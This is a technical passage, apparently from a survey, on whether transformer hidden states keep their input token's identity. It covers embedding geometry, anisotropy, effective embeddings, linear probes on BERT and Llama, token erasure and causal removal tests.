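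Real updates are rarely at exact right angles to the embedding. If $u$ has cosine $\rho$ with $e$, the formula becomes

$$\cos(h, e) = \frac{1 + k\rho}{\sqrt{1 + 2k\rho + k^2}}$$

and with a long update, a slight tilt matters a great deal. For $k = 9$:

| Cosine of update with embedding ($\rho$) | Amount of $e$ in the state ($1 + k\rho$) | Cosine of state with embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.208 |
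| 0 | 1.0 | 0.110 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.011 |

In the last row, the layers have cancelled nine-tenths of the embedding. The middle column equals $h \cdot e / \lVert e\rVert^2$, which is easy to measure. Reporting it next to the cosine helps to distinguish an embedding that later layers have cancelled from one that is still present but small relative to what they have added.

### How high a chance match can be

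To rank first, the right token only has to beat the best of the wrong ones. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.022 for $d = 2{,}048$. Among $V$ random directions, the largest cosine with a given state is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln V}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 50{,}000}{2{,}048}} \approx 0.103$$

The state with $k = 9$ has a cosine of 0.110 with its own embedding, just above the formula's estimate of the highest cosine expected by chance. The formula slightly overstates this maximum for a vocabulary of this size, and the average is closer to 0.09. If the update were exactly orthogonal to the embedding, the correct token would rank first more than 98% of the time.

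Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaCO*, derived a similar threshold for a different purpose. They build language models that generate text by gradually removing noise from embeddings, so they needed to know how much noise a token can take before another token overtakes it in the cosine ranking. Their noise is random, so it can tilt towards the original embedding or away from it. The original token keeps first place about half the time when the noise is this many times as long as the embedding:

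$$k_{1/2} \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}}{m_N} \sim \sqrt{\frac{d}{2 \ln N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of other tokens and $m_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ standard normal variables. With 4,096 dimensions and 130,067 other tokens, $m_N$ is 4.44, below the 4.85 that $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ gives, and the predicted ratio is 14.4. The measured ratio on pretrained embeddings was 14.2. The cosine at that ratio is only about 0.07.

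In the example with $k = 9$, 2,048 dimensions and 50,000 tokens, the same approximation gives the right token just under an 80% chance of ranking first. The drop from 98% comes entirely from letting the update tilt at random. A transformer's layers don't add random noise. They may push the state towards a next token or cancel the input, so the threshold can't predict the layer at which a real token loses first place. It does show how much unrelated material the state can contain before the comparison becomes unreliable.

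An incorrect token is more likely to rank above the correct one if their embeddings are similar. By the formula of Jia and colleagues, at 14.2 times the embedding's length, the chance is about 0.07% for an unrelated token and about 1.2% for a token whose embedding has a cosine of 0.5 with the correct one. In eight pretrained models, they found that over 94% of token pairs had cosines between −0.1 and 0.1, though each token had a few similar tokens.

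Many of those competitors are the same word written differently. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, looked up nearest neighbours in the embedding tables of six recent models. For "run", the closest rows were forms such as "Run", ".run" and "run" with a leading space. Across all the test words, about half of the five nearest neighbours were such variants. An input-side readout that misses the exact token may therefore still return the right word.

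### Shared offsets and the narrow cone

The vectors in some embedding tables are far from randomly oriented. The forum participants who reported the average cosine of 0.960 for GPT-Neo found that it was caused by a large constant offset shared by the model's embeddings. The embeddings have an average length of 11.4, and their mean vector has a length of 11.

To see the effect, write each embedding as $e_i = \mu + r_i$, where $\mu$ is the mean vector and $r_i$ is the part specific to token $i$. If the specific parts are at right angles to $\mu$ and to each other, then

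$$\cos(e_i, e_j) \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2} \approx \left(\frac{11}{11.4}\right)^2 \approx 0.93$$

A second calculation in the discussion also gave 0.93. After subtracting the mean, the average cosine was 0.0024.

Two separate sources on BERT provide a check on the formula. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives an average length of 1.410 for BERT's embeddings in regular use and a common component of length 0.937, from which the formula gives an average cosine of 0.44. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, measured 0.442 in the uncased base version of BERT. For the smallest GPT-2, he measured 0.270, a little above the forum's 0.225.

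Researchers first described embeddings like these as crowding into a narrow cone. According to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), later work found that they spread almost evenly around their own centre, which lies away from the origin. Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so when the centre is far from the origin relative to the embeddings' spread, the angles between them are small and they appear to form a narrow cone.

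The offset appears to come from training the output vectors. The prediction loss pulls the correct token's output vector towards the final hidden state and pushes all the others away from it. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) analyses a setup in which the gradient for token $i$ is $(p_i - y_i)h$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 otherwise. These gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, so on their own they can't move the average vector. But Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales each update using a running estimate of the size of past gradients, and the rescaled updates no longer cancel.

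If this is right, models with tied matrices should carry the offset into $W_E$, while an untied input table could largely avoid it. Shravan's reported figures are compatible with this. The average raw cosine was 0.45 in SmolLM2-135M and 0.13 in Llama-3.2-1B, both tied, but 0.02 in Qwen3-32B and 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3, both untied. The untied models are also far larger, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tying.

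An offset in the embeddings affects dot products and cosine similarity differently. When forum participants took the dot product of each GPT-Neo token embedding with every embedding in the vocabulary, the longest vector scored highest for every input token. In GPT-2, the input token itself nearly always scored highest. Cosine similarity avoids the failure seen in GPT-Neo, since every vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, but GPT-Neo's cosine scores fall in a narrow range near 1.

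Subtracting the mean embedding from the input embeddings leaves the hidden states uncentred. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work in which hidden states also shift in a common direction, and subtracting their mean left them almost evenly spread. The hidden states therefore need to be centred too, using a separate mean for each layer. Each layer's mean is computed over running text, where common tokens count many times, while the mean of $W_E$ usually counts each token once. Because of this difference, it is worth checking whether the result depends on how tokens are weighted.

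### A few dominant dimensions

Centring GPT-Neo's embeddings brought their average cosine close to zero, but positive and negative values can cancel in an average. The average absolute cosine in the forum check was 0.183, compared with about 0.029 for random vectors in GPT-Neo's 768 dimensions. The centred embeddings are as similar to one another as random vectors in about 19 dimensions, where two vectors can be very similar by chance.

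*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) objects to treating centring as a cure for uneven embeddings, because subtracting the same vector from every embedding leaves their covariance unchanged. Covariance describes how much the vectors vary in each direction and how those variations relate, and it determines whether they use all directions equally.

In an extreme case, one coordinate can largely determine the similarity. If two hidden states with 768 entries both have 50 in the same coordinate and random values of 1 or −1 in the other 767, their cosine is about $2{,}500/3{,}267 \approx 0.77$, even though they have only the large entry in common. The same problem arises when comparing such a state with $W_E$. If all the embedding entries are about equally large, the large coordinate typically contributes almost twice as much to a token's score as the other 767 together, so the top tokens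 will mostly be those with a high value in that coordinate.

*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reviews earlier work that reports such "rogue dimensions" in actual transformers. To correct tests of bias in word embeddings, it proposes whitening, which removes the correlations between dimensions and gives them all the same variance. Whitening can also magnify dimensions that contain mostly noise. If a match appears only after whitening, the token information may be real, but the raw vectors don't point in the same direction.

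*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) found hidden states with unusually large norms in every Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen2 model it examined, especially at the first token. Within a model, these states pointed in very similar directions across layers and tokens. Their nearest embedding will mostly reflect that common direction, so they should be left out of averages or reported separately.

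### The effective embedding

In GPT-2, the row of $W_E$ may be the wrong vector to look for. A participant in the GPT-Neo discussion suggested, with medium confidence, that GPT-2's first attention layer does little and that its first MLP is in practice part of the embedding. Disabling that MLP ruined the model's performance, but disabling other MLPs did not.

*Copy Suppression* turned this idea into a definition. The effective embedding of a token is the output of the first MLP when attention is switched off:

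$$\hat{e}_t = \mathrm{MLP}_0(e_t)$$

This component depends only on the token, not on the surrounding text. It is part of $u$ in $h = e + u$, so it stays in the state even when $e$ is deleted, as in the earlier test on GPT-2 Small.

The researchers also tested whether a later layer can read the token from this vector. One attention head near the end of GPT-2 Small attends to earlier copies of the token that the model is about to predict. The researchers used one token's output vector as the head's query and the effective embeddings of the whole vocabulary as candidates. For 95.72% of tokens, the matching candidate scored highest. This is good evidence that the effective embedding carries token identity in a form that GPT-2 uses, although the test relied on the model's weights and artificial inputs.

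On real text the match was weaker. The researchers took important tokens that the head had attended to and kept only the part of their states along the effective embedding. Attention to those tokens, which had averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. The researchers got a better reference by running the model with attention restricted to the start-of-text marker and the current token, then taking the state just before the head. With this "context-free residual state", the median fall was 0.06. Later layers evidently keep changing how the state represents the token, even without context.

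Context also affects the hidden state early. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how models assemble words that the tokenizer has split into pieces. Removing the output of the second layer's MLP lowered a score for successful assembly from 0.95 to 0.78, and removing the first layer's MLP output had a similar effect. Removing MLP outputs past the first few layers had almost no effect. After two layers, the hidden state at the last piece of a split word may therefore represent the whole word, which neither the embedding nor the effective embedding of that piece can do.

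Shravan saw an equally quick change in a small GPT-2 trained from scratch. In the embedding table, the neighbours of "nation" included "Nation", "world" and "population". After two layers they were "gamer", "fullback" and "NASL", a former football league. This model had 124 million parameters and trained on only 2.5 billion tokens, so larger models may behave differently.

To use effective embeddings, one would compute $\hat{e}_t$ for every vocabulary token and use them in place of the rows of $W_E$. Doing this for the passages in nostalgebraist's post would help show whether GPT-2 loses the input token in its early jump or mostly changes the token's form.

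### Separating the token from its context

Similarity that comes from the input token can also be mistaken for similarity with another cause. In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) studied how early a hidden state starts to resemble its final state. They ran six models from the Gemma, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3 families on 1,024 passages of 256 tokens. At the last position of each passage, they compared the state after every layer with its own final state and with the final states of the other 1,023 passages.

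From the first layer on, states were closer to their own final state than to the average alternative. This could be simply because the residual stream carries the same input embedding into both states, so the similarity is not necessarily an early sign of the coming prediction.

The first control used new comparison banks in which every passage ended in the same token. The researchers collected 40 passages from different documents for each of 50 common tokens, which gave each state 39 same-token alternatives. They also built a bank of 39 passages with other final tokens. In all six models, states still tended to be closer to their own final states, but by smaller margins. After the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36.4% of the same-token alternatives were closer to the state in cosine distance than its own final state was, compared with 5.8% of the different-token alternatives. In Gemma-7B, the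 shares were 25.3% and 5.9%. Much, but not all, of the early advantage therefore came from the shared token.

The second control removed the input-embedding direction. With $\bar{e}$ as the embedding scaled to length 1, the researchers replaced each state by

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \bar{e})\,\bar{e}$$

and treated its final state in the same way. Under cosine distance, the preference again survived from the first layer in all six models, with average margins from 0.016 in Gemma-2B to 0.112 in Gemma-7B. Euclidean distance gave a less stable result. The preference now appeared only at layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 5 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and layer 13 in Qwen2.5-7B. In five of the models, about half of the alternatives were closer than the state's own final state after the first layer, roughly what chance would give.

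Projecting out a token's input embedding $e$ can leave the token identifiable from the hidden state. If the state contains both $e$ and an effective embedding orthogonal to it, the projection removes $e$ and leaves the effective embedding unchanged. The projection can also reveal the token to someone who knows about the edit, because the edited state has an inner product of exactly zero with that token's embedding, while its inner products with the other 50,000 or so embeddings will almost all be nonzero. Mudarisov and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility that token identity in other directions contributes to what remained after the projection.

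The same-token bank is the stronger control because it doesn't require knowing where the model stores the token. Every alternative shares the token's embedding, its effective embedding and any other vector that depends on the token alone, so any remaining difference must come from the rest of the passage. That difference could still be context that the residual stream simply carries forward, so the result doesn't prove that the model has begun to form its prediction.

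### Checks for a careful comparison

A study that compares hidden states with $W_E$ should start with a baseline from the same model and layer. One option is to score each state against the input tokens of other states, which preserves the real offsets and dominant dimensions. Random vectors are a useful second baseline because they can have recognizable words among their neighbours. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) looked up random vectors among GPT-2 Medium's embeddings in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* and found neighbours that included "ranch" and "Station".

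Results should include the correct token's rank and cosine, with and without centring. Two per-layer diagnostics from *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) help readers interpret these results. One is the average cosine over 10,000 random pairs of states. The other is the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors. This ratio is near 1 when a common offset dominates.

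The division matters because the mean vector can be long simply because the embeddings are long. Shravan reports a mean vector of length 22 for the embeddings of GPT-OSS-120B, more than 60 times the length in four of the other five models, and treats it as a sign of extreme crowding. But the average raw cosine in that model is only 0.05, so its embeddings are probably just very long. Neither diagnostic reliably detects dominant dimensions. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) uses IsoScore for that, which measures how evenly the vectors vary across all dimensions and doesn't depend on the mean.

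Unused tokens also need to be removed from the vocabulary. BERT has 994 of them, and their embeddings have an average length of 1.161. They share a component of length 1.154, so any two of them have a cosine of about 0.99. If one is close to a hidden state, hundreds of others will be too, and they can fill the top of the ranking. Some vectors are also hubs, close to many unrelated hidden states, a problem that LatentLens shares. It helps to count how often each token appears among the top results, and to score spelling variants separately from exact matches.

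If the right token still ranks poorly, the next step is to try the effective embedding or a context-free state from the same layer. A learned linear map can undo a consistent rotation, but recovering the token this way doesn't show that the state resembles the token's embedding. Researchers who attribute a similarity to context should repeat the comparison among passages that end in the same token.

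## Trained probes that recover the input token

Trained probes can often identify a token after its hidden state has stopped resembling the input embedding. In BERT, a linear probe identified the right token for 93% of last-layer states, although direct comparison became unreliable at much earlier layers. But the probe only had to choose among the tokens of one short text, and later studies that used the whole vocabulary found that token recovery declined more with depth.

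### Recoverable and aligned information

A token is recoverable from a hidden state $h$ if $g(h)$ identifies the token for some function $g$ that is the same for all texts. Alignment with the input embedding is the special case in which $g$ leaves the state unchanged. Most studies allow only linear functions, $g(h) = Ah$, where $A$ is a matrix learned from examples.

The earlier example hid the token by rotating the whole state. A model can also keep a copy of the token in other directions. Suppose it has four dimensions, with "cat" at $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and "sat" at $(0, 1, 0, 0)$. An early layer writes a copy of the token into the last two dimensions. Later layers cancel most of the original and add a hint of the next word, so the state at "cat" becomes $(0.1, 0.3, 2, 0)$. Its cosine is now 0.05 with "cat" and 0.15 with "sat", and EmbeddingLens returns "sat". The copy is intact, however, and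 this matrix moves it back to the front:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Ah = (2, 0, 0, 0)$$

The result has a cosine of 1 with "cat". The effective embedding that the first MLP writes in GPT-2 Small is a real example of such a copy.

Training adjusts the entries of $A$ until $Ah$ points towards the right embedding for as many training states as possible, so nobody needs to know in advance where the copy is. A single matrix works only if the model stores tokens in much the same way from one text to the next. It could not undo a different rotation for every state. A more flexible probe, such as an MLP, can undo more complicated encodings, but it may also compute things that the model itself never computes.

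### The 2019 experiment on BERT

After the first layer, attention connects vectors that already mix several words, though researchers often draw it as links between words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether the vector at a word's position still represents that word. They used BERT-base (12 layers, 768 dimensions) and the development set of a paraphrase corpus, which has 408 sentence pairs and 21,723 tokens in total. The pairs range from 26 to 92 tokens, with a stated average of 58.

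For each token, they recorded the vector that entered the first layer and the hidden state after every layer. They then tried to match each state to its input vector with no map, with a linear map, and with an MLP that had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. In each case, they looked for the nearest input vector in the same example. They ran everything once with cosine distance and once with L2 (straight-line) distance, which also depends on the vectors' lengths. They trained separate maps for each layer on 70% of the examples, and the test examples contained no sentence from the training set.

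Without a map, the states stayed close to their input vectors up to about layer 4. After that, the share of correct matches fell steadily. A linear map with cosine distance still identified 93% of the tokens at the last layer, and the MLP did hardly any better. L2 distance gave lower scores, so Brunner and colleagues infer that BERT encodes token identity mainly in a vector's direction.

They also tested the maps on layers other than the ones used for training. A map trained on layer 1 scored below 70% on layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 scored 94% on that layer, and its score rose almost steadily at earlier layers, back to layer 1. One plausible explanation is that a layer 1 map can rely on the original embedding, which later fades, while a layer 12 map must rely on traces of the token that last to the final layer and are already present in the early ones.

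The last layer was unusual in that even maps from layer 11 transferred poorly to it. Brunner and colleagues suspect that the cause is BERT's second training task, judging whether one sentence follows another. That task uses only the first position of the last layer, so training may have adapted this layer differently from the others.

### What the 93% measures

The probe picked the right token from 58 candidates 93% of the time, compared with 1.7% for random guessing, so it found a great deal of information. Searching the whole vocabulary would still be much harder. If the 57 wrong candidates are independent, a 93% success rate means each one beats the right token about 0.13% of the time. At that rate, about 38 of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens would rank above the right one.

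That estimate is crude. Errors may cluster at a few difficult positions, in which case most tokens would still rank first. The other tokens in a sentence are also unusually easy to confuse with the input token, because attention mixes them into the state. Even so, the 93% can't be treated as a full-vocabulary score.

The targets were also sums rather than plain rows of $W_E$. BERT adds two vectors to each token embedding, one for the token's position and one for whether it is in the first or second sentence. Some of this information was necessary, because paraphrases repeat many words and only the added vectors distinguish one copy of "business" from another. But each position occurs only once in an example, so the probe could also find the right candidate from a state that encoded nothing except its position.

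In reply, Brunner and colleagues cite earlier work that found BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. Tokens remain identifiable well beyond that layer, so position can't be the only clue. This only partly answers the objection, because a rough idea of both the position and the word could narrow 58 candidates to one or two.

In an appendix experiment, Brunner and colleagues trained maps to recover the tokens one, two or three places away, and these did much worse than maps trained to recover the token itself. A state that encodes position 20 also determines position 21, and a linear map could learn the shift. If the maps relied mostly on position, they would therefore recover the neighbours nearly as easily as the token itself. The gap suggests that much of the score comes from the token's identity. Exactly how much is unclear because they didn't report a run with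 token embeddings alone as the targets.

Common tokens appear in both the training and test examples even though the sentences are different, so the matrix could learn what those tokens look like in BERT's later layers without learning a general way to recover the input. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about its probes for spelling, since a word left out of training can still end in a token that the probe has seen. Testing the matrix on tokens absent from the training data would show whether it can recover tokens it hasn't seen.

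Brunner and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other collections of text and got similar curves. The examples in one collection averaged only 11 tokens, which raises the chance level to 9%.

### How much of a state comes from its own token

Being able to name a token from a state doesn't reveal how much of the state depends on it. To measure this, Brunner and colleagues calculated how strongly the state at position $j$ reacts to a small change in each input vector $x_i$:

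$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial h_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

The numerator is the size of the gradient, and the denominator makes the shares of all input tokens add up to 1.

| After layer | Median share of the state's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

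After a single layer, more than two-thirds of the influence on a typical state already comes from other tokens. This is compatible with the 93% recovery rate because that influence is divided among many tokens. At the last layer, the remaining 89% is spread over 57 tokens and averages about 1.6% each, so an input token with a 10.7% share usually still stands out.

At the last layer, another token influences the hidden state more than the input token does at 30% of positions, but the probe fails at only about 7%. The probe therefore recovers the input token at about 23% of positions, at least, where another token has more influence. This can happen because a gradient measures sensitivity, and a small but consistent trace can be enough to identify a word. Nouns, verbs and adjectives kept a larger share of their own input than prepositions and determiners such as "the".

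### Token erasure in Llama models

The training objective affects how much mutual information a state shares with its input token, so results for BERT may not apply to models that predict the next token. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on two such models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They used separate probes at each layer to predict the current token, the next token and each of the three previous tokens.

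These probes lacked both advantages of the BERT experiment, because they scored every token in the vocabulary (32,000 in Llama-2 and 128,000 in Llama-3) and their targets contained no position vectors. They were trained on 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. On about 273,000 other tokens from the Pile, the Llama-2 probes were gradually less accurate in deeper layers at recovering the current and previous tokens, and more accurate at predicting the next one.

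Feucht and colleagues also tested the probes on prompts about real places, people and works, using only those that the model completed correctly (5,063 for Llama-2). The loss was much sharper at the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", where accuracy for both the current and previous tokens fell steeply in the early layers. Accuracy fell much less at the first and middle tokens of names. For single-token names, the probes recovered the previous token nearly 100% of the time.

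The same thing happened at the last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia, and again in Llama-3. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure. They propose that the early layers combine the pieces into a unit with its own meaning and overwrite the pieces in the process. Llama-2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which refers to a compass direction. The whole word is available only at the last piece, so one would expect the model to assemble it there.

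To test whether the probes had instead seen too few names during training, Feucht and colleagues checked how often the test sequences occurred in the training data. The rates were similar for names and other text, with a median of zero for both. Removing the few frequent sequences from the comparison didn't change the result.

This check doesn't rule out a change in encoding. A probe trained on ordinary text learns the encoding that most tokens share. If the last token of a name stores the name's pieces in different directions, the probe will fail there even though the pieces are still present. Training a probe only on the last tokens of names and long words could show whether the pieces are lost or just encoded differently.

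Feucht and colleagues also used erasure to search for the units that a model treats as words. For each token, they measured how far the probability of the right answer fell between layers 1 and 9:

$$\delta(t, i) = P^{(1)}(t+i) - P^{(9)}(t+i)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the state and $t+i$ is the position of the token that the probe predicts. A sequence's score rises if its states lose information about tokens inside the sequence, and falls if they lose information about tokens before it. In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring sequences were "dramatic" and "twists", both of which Llama-2 splits into multiple tokens.

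On 500 Wikipedia articles, the erasure method returned about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. It found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles, so its list of the model's vocabulary is far from complete. For Llama-3, only 5% of the sequences from Wikipedia and 3% of those from the Pile were words or names. Many of the others were longer phrases, such as "gold medalists". Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama-3's larger token vocabulary leaves fewer single words to assemble from several tokens. Some of these phrases may also be errors, since there is no authoritative list of a model's internal words to check them against.

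### From word pieces to whole words

Words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole allow a more direct test, because each has a row in the input embedding matrix $W_E$. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split such words into random pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They fed the pieces to Llama-2-7B after up to 100 tokens of the original text and compared the hidden state at the last piece with every row of $W_E$, without training a map.

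From about layer 8, the best match was usually the whole word. The success rate peaked above 80% at layer 15, and 93.2% of the words were the best match in at least one layer. When the words had typos instead of cuts, the model recovered the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time at its best layer.

An input-side readout can therefore be informative even when it does not return the input token. At "ts", EmbeddingLens would return "cats", a token that never appeared in the input. A study that counts only exact matches would report that the state had lost its token, even though the state had aligned with the embedding of a larger unit.

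Words that are always split have no row in $W_E$, so Kaplan and colleagues instead inserted the state at a word's last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of words, it did not succeed with a state from any layer.

This result is evidence against taking "erasure" literally. The new prompt contained none of the original text, so the state had to carry enough information to produce every piece of the word. It seems that for many words, the pieces can still be recovered through the word they form, even if a linear probe can no longer read them individually. The proof that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states is another reason to read "forgotten" as "no longer accessible to this probe".

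Kaplan and colleagues also compared 10,000 real words with nonsense words made by shuffling their pieces. A simple classifier told the two apart with 89% accuracy from the hidden state at the last piece, but only 61% from the state at the piece before it. This fits the idea that the model recognizes a word at its end.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* adds causal evidence. The researchers paired split words that share their last piece, where Llama-2-7B assembles one word well and the other badly. They copied the output of the second layer's attention from the good case into the bad one. This closed 53% of the gap in similarity to the intact word, so the copied vector carried much of the necessary information from the earlier piece. Similarity also mattered for behaviour. Among the fifth of split words whose states came closest to the intact word, the model's top next-token prediction was unchanged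 in 78% of cases, compared with 24% in the bottom fifth. The method covers only words that also exist as single tokens, so it can't confirm the same process for names like "Star Wars".

### Probes on newer models

The closest modern counterpart to the BERT experiment comes from Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They studied Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce text embeddings. At each layer they trained a linear map with an offset and compared the result with every row of $W_E$ by cosine similarity:

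$$s_t = \cos\left(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell,\; e_t\right)$$

Training starts with $W_\ell$ as the identity and $b_\ell$ at zero, so the probe begins as EmbeddingLens and learns only corrections to it. A weak penalty discourages large changes to $W_\ell$. The candidates are the whole vocabulary and the targets are plain token embeddings, which removes the two main doubts about the 93% figure.

Token identity was easy to recover in the earliest layers and hardest to recover in roughly the middle half of the network. Recovery then partly improved before declining near the end. The steady loss with depth seen in BERT therefore does not hold for all models.

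The partial return suggests that the dip in the middle layers is mainly a change in how the state encodes the token, which makes it harder for a linear map to read. In a model that reads only from left to right, earlier positions may help to guess the current token, but they don't contain it. If a linear map recovers the token better from layer 20 than from layer 14, most of the information it uses must therefore have passed through the state at layer 14. This reasoning doesn't apply to one of the embedding models, which attends in both directions.

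Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for a related property, the base form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, the accuracy of linear probes was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the early layers and lower in later ones. It fell most in BERT-type models and least in large next-token models. Accuracy for grammatical form, such as past tense or plural, stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 throughout. In Turkish, where words take many endings, accuracy for the base form fell from 0.95 to 0.25.

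The steep decline in BERT-type models contrasts with the earlier 93%, but the tasks differ. These probes chose among the base forms of all the words in a corpus and couldn't use position to pick a candidate. Rare words caused most of their errors.

Li and Subramani also tested whether their probes had merely memorized the training words. They gave each word form a random label, so "walk" and "walked" could get unrelated labels, and trained the same probes to predict these labels. The probes predicted the random labels about as well as the real base forms, so their high accuracy on base forms doesn't show that the model groups "walk" with "walked".

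Control tasks that assign a random label to each word form also test whether hidden states preserve token identity, because a probe can predict these labels only if the state identifies the word form. *Amnesic Probing* makes this point about earlier control tasks, where probes often performed well because the states held strong lexical information. Success on random labels is therefore good evidence that the word can be recovered from the state, though weak evidence about grammar or meaning.

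### From recovery to use

None of these scores shows that the model uses the token, because training rewards a probe for finding any pattern that predicts the right answer, including patterns that no later layer uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) demonstrated the problem in small models trained to close nested brackets. Linear probes could estimate how deeply the brackets were nested, but on the harder versions of the task, removing the directions the probes had found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to its partner, reduced accuracy by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4 points.

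Removal isn't conclusive either. Sharma and colleagues intervened on the inputs to attention instead and found that the same directions help determine which tokens the model attends to, a role the first test did not detect.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two controls for removal tests. The drop in performance must exceed the drop from removing an equal amount of random information, and adding the correct information back should restore most of the performance. The paper also recommends newer removal methods that remove less unrelated information. Barez and colleagues describe a complementary test, which copies the probed component from one input into another and checks whether the output changes to match. This tests whether the information is enough to produce a behaviour, while removing the information tests whether the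 behaviour depends on it.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, applied a removal test to words read from the input side. They gave models multiple-choice questions spelled out one character at a time, then used the input embedding matrix to see which of the original tokens reappeared in the hidden states. A token counted as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any character position. For one set of easy science questions, the results at each model's best layer were:

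| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with single characters | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy, so the amount of recoverable information doesn't predict how much accuracy a model keeps. To test whether the recovered words mattered, Yang and colleagues removed each word's direction from the hidden states at its characters, in every layer from a chosen one onward. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal started in the early layers but changed little when it started late.

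In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, yet removing their directions there did great damage. Removing them in later layers hardly mattered, although most tokens were recoverable by then. The layers where a probe succeeds most often may therefore not be the ones where the model uses the token most. Part of the contrast could come from the experiment's design, since an intervention that starts early also alters more layers. The removed directions were also columns of $W_U$, while the recovery scores used $W_E$, and these vectors differ in a model with separate matrices.

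Another approach builds the map from the model's own weights, so the information it extracts is at least in a form that the model's components can read. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, built two such maps for Llama-2-7b, one from attention heads that copy exact tokens and one from heads that copy meanings. Each map is the sum of the matrices that its heads apply to the states they read. The map for meanings raised the success rate of analogies such as "Athens − Greece + China = Beijing" from 47% with raw states to 80%. The map for tokens worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". The model had heads that could extract both kinds of information, but neither was fully visible in the raw distances between states.

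These heads also show where a model uses exact tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, disabled the 32 most important token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b by replacing their outputs with averages. When asked to repeat a sentence, the model then paraphrased it. It also lost its ability to copy nonsense, but could still translate words. When the intact model is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token-copying heads attend to "window", the next token they need. The meaning-copying heads attend to "ane", the last piece, where the erasure probes could no longer read the individual tokens.

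## Training experiments on objectives and shared embedding matrices

BERT and Llama differ in size, depth, data and training task, so controlled training experiments are needed to show which of these determines how long an input token stays recoverable. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same network on the same text for three different tasks and followed the input token through its layers in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. Lopardo and colleagues studied weight tying, which changes the reference vectors that an input-side readout relies on.

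### One network, three training tasks

Voita and colleagues trained three models, each using a transformer encoder with six layers and 512 dimensions. They trained one to predict the next word, one to fill in masked words, as BERT does, and one to translate English into German. In the translation model, they examined only the encoder, the half that processes the English sentence. All three models started from the same initial parameters and were trained on the same English text, taken from 5.8 million pairs of translated sentences.

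Masked training selects 15% of the tokens as targets. It replaces 80% of these with a mask token and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token for every target.

The models differed in more than their training task. The next-word model could use only the words to the left, while the other two could use the whole sentence. The masked model trained for a million steps, and the others trained until they stopped improving. But the same patterns appeared when Voita and colleagues changed the initial parameters, switched to English–French data and varied the amount of text from 2.5 million to 38 million sentence pairs.

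### Estimating mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a token $T$ and a hidden state $H$ it is

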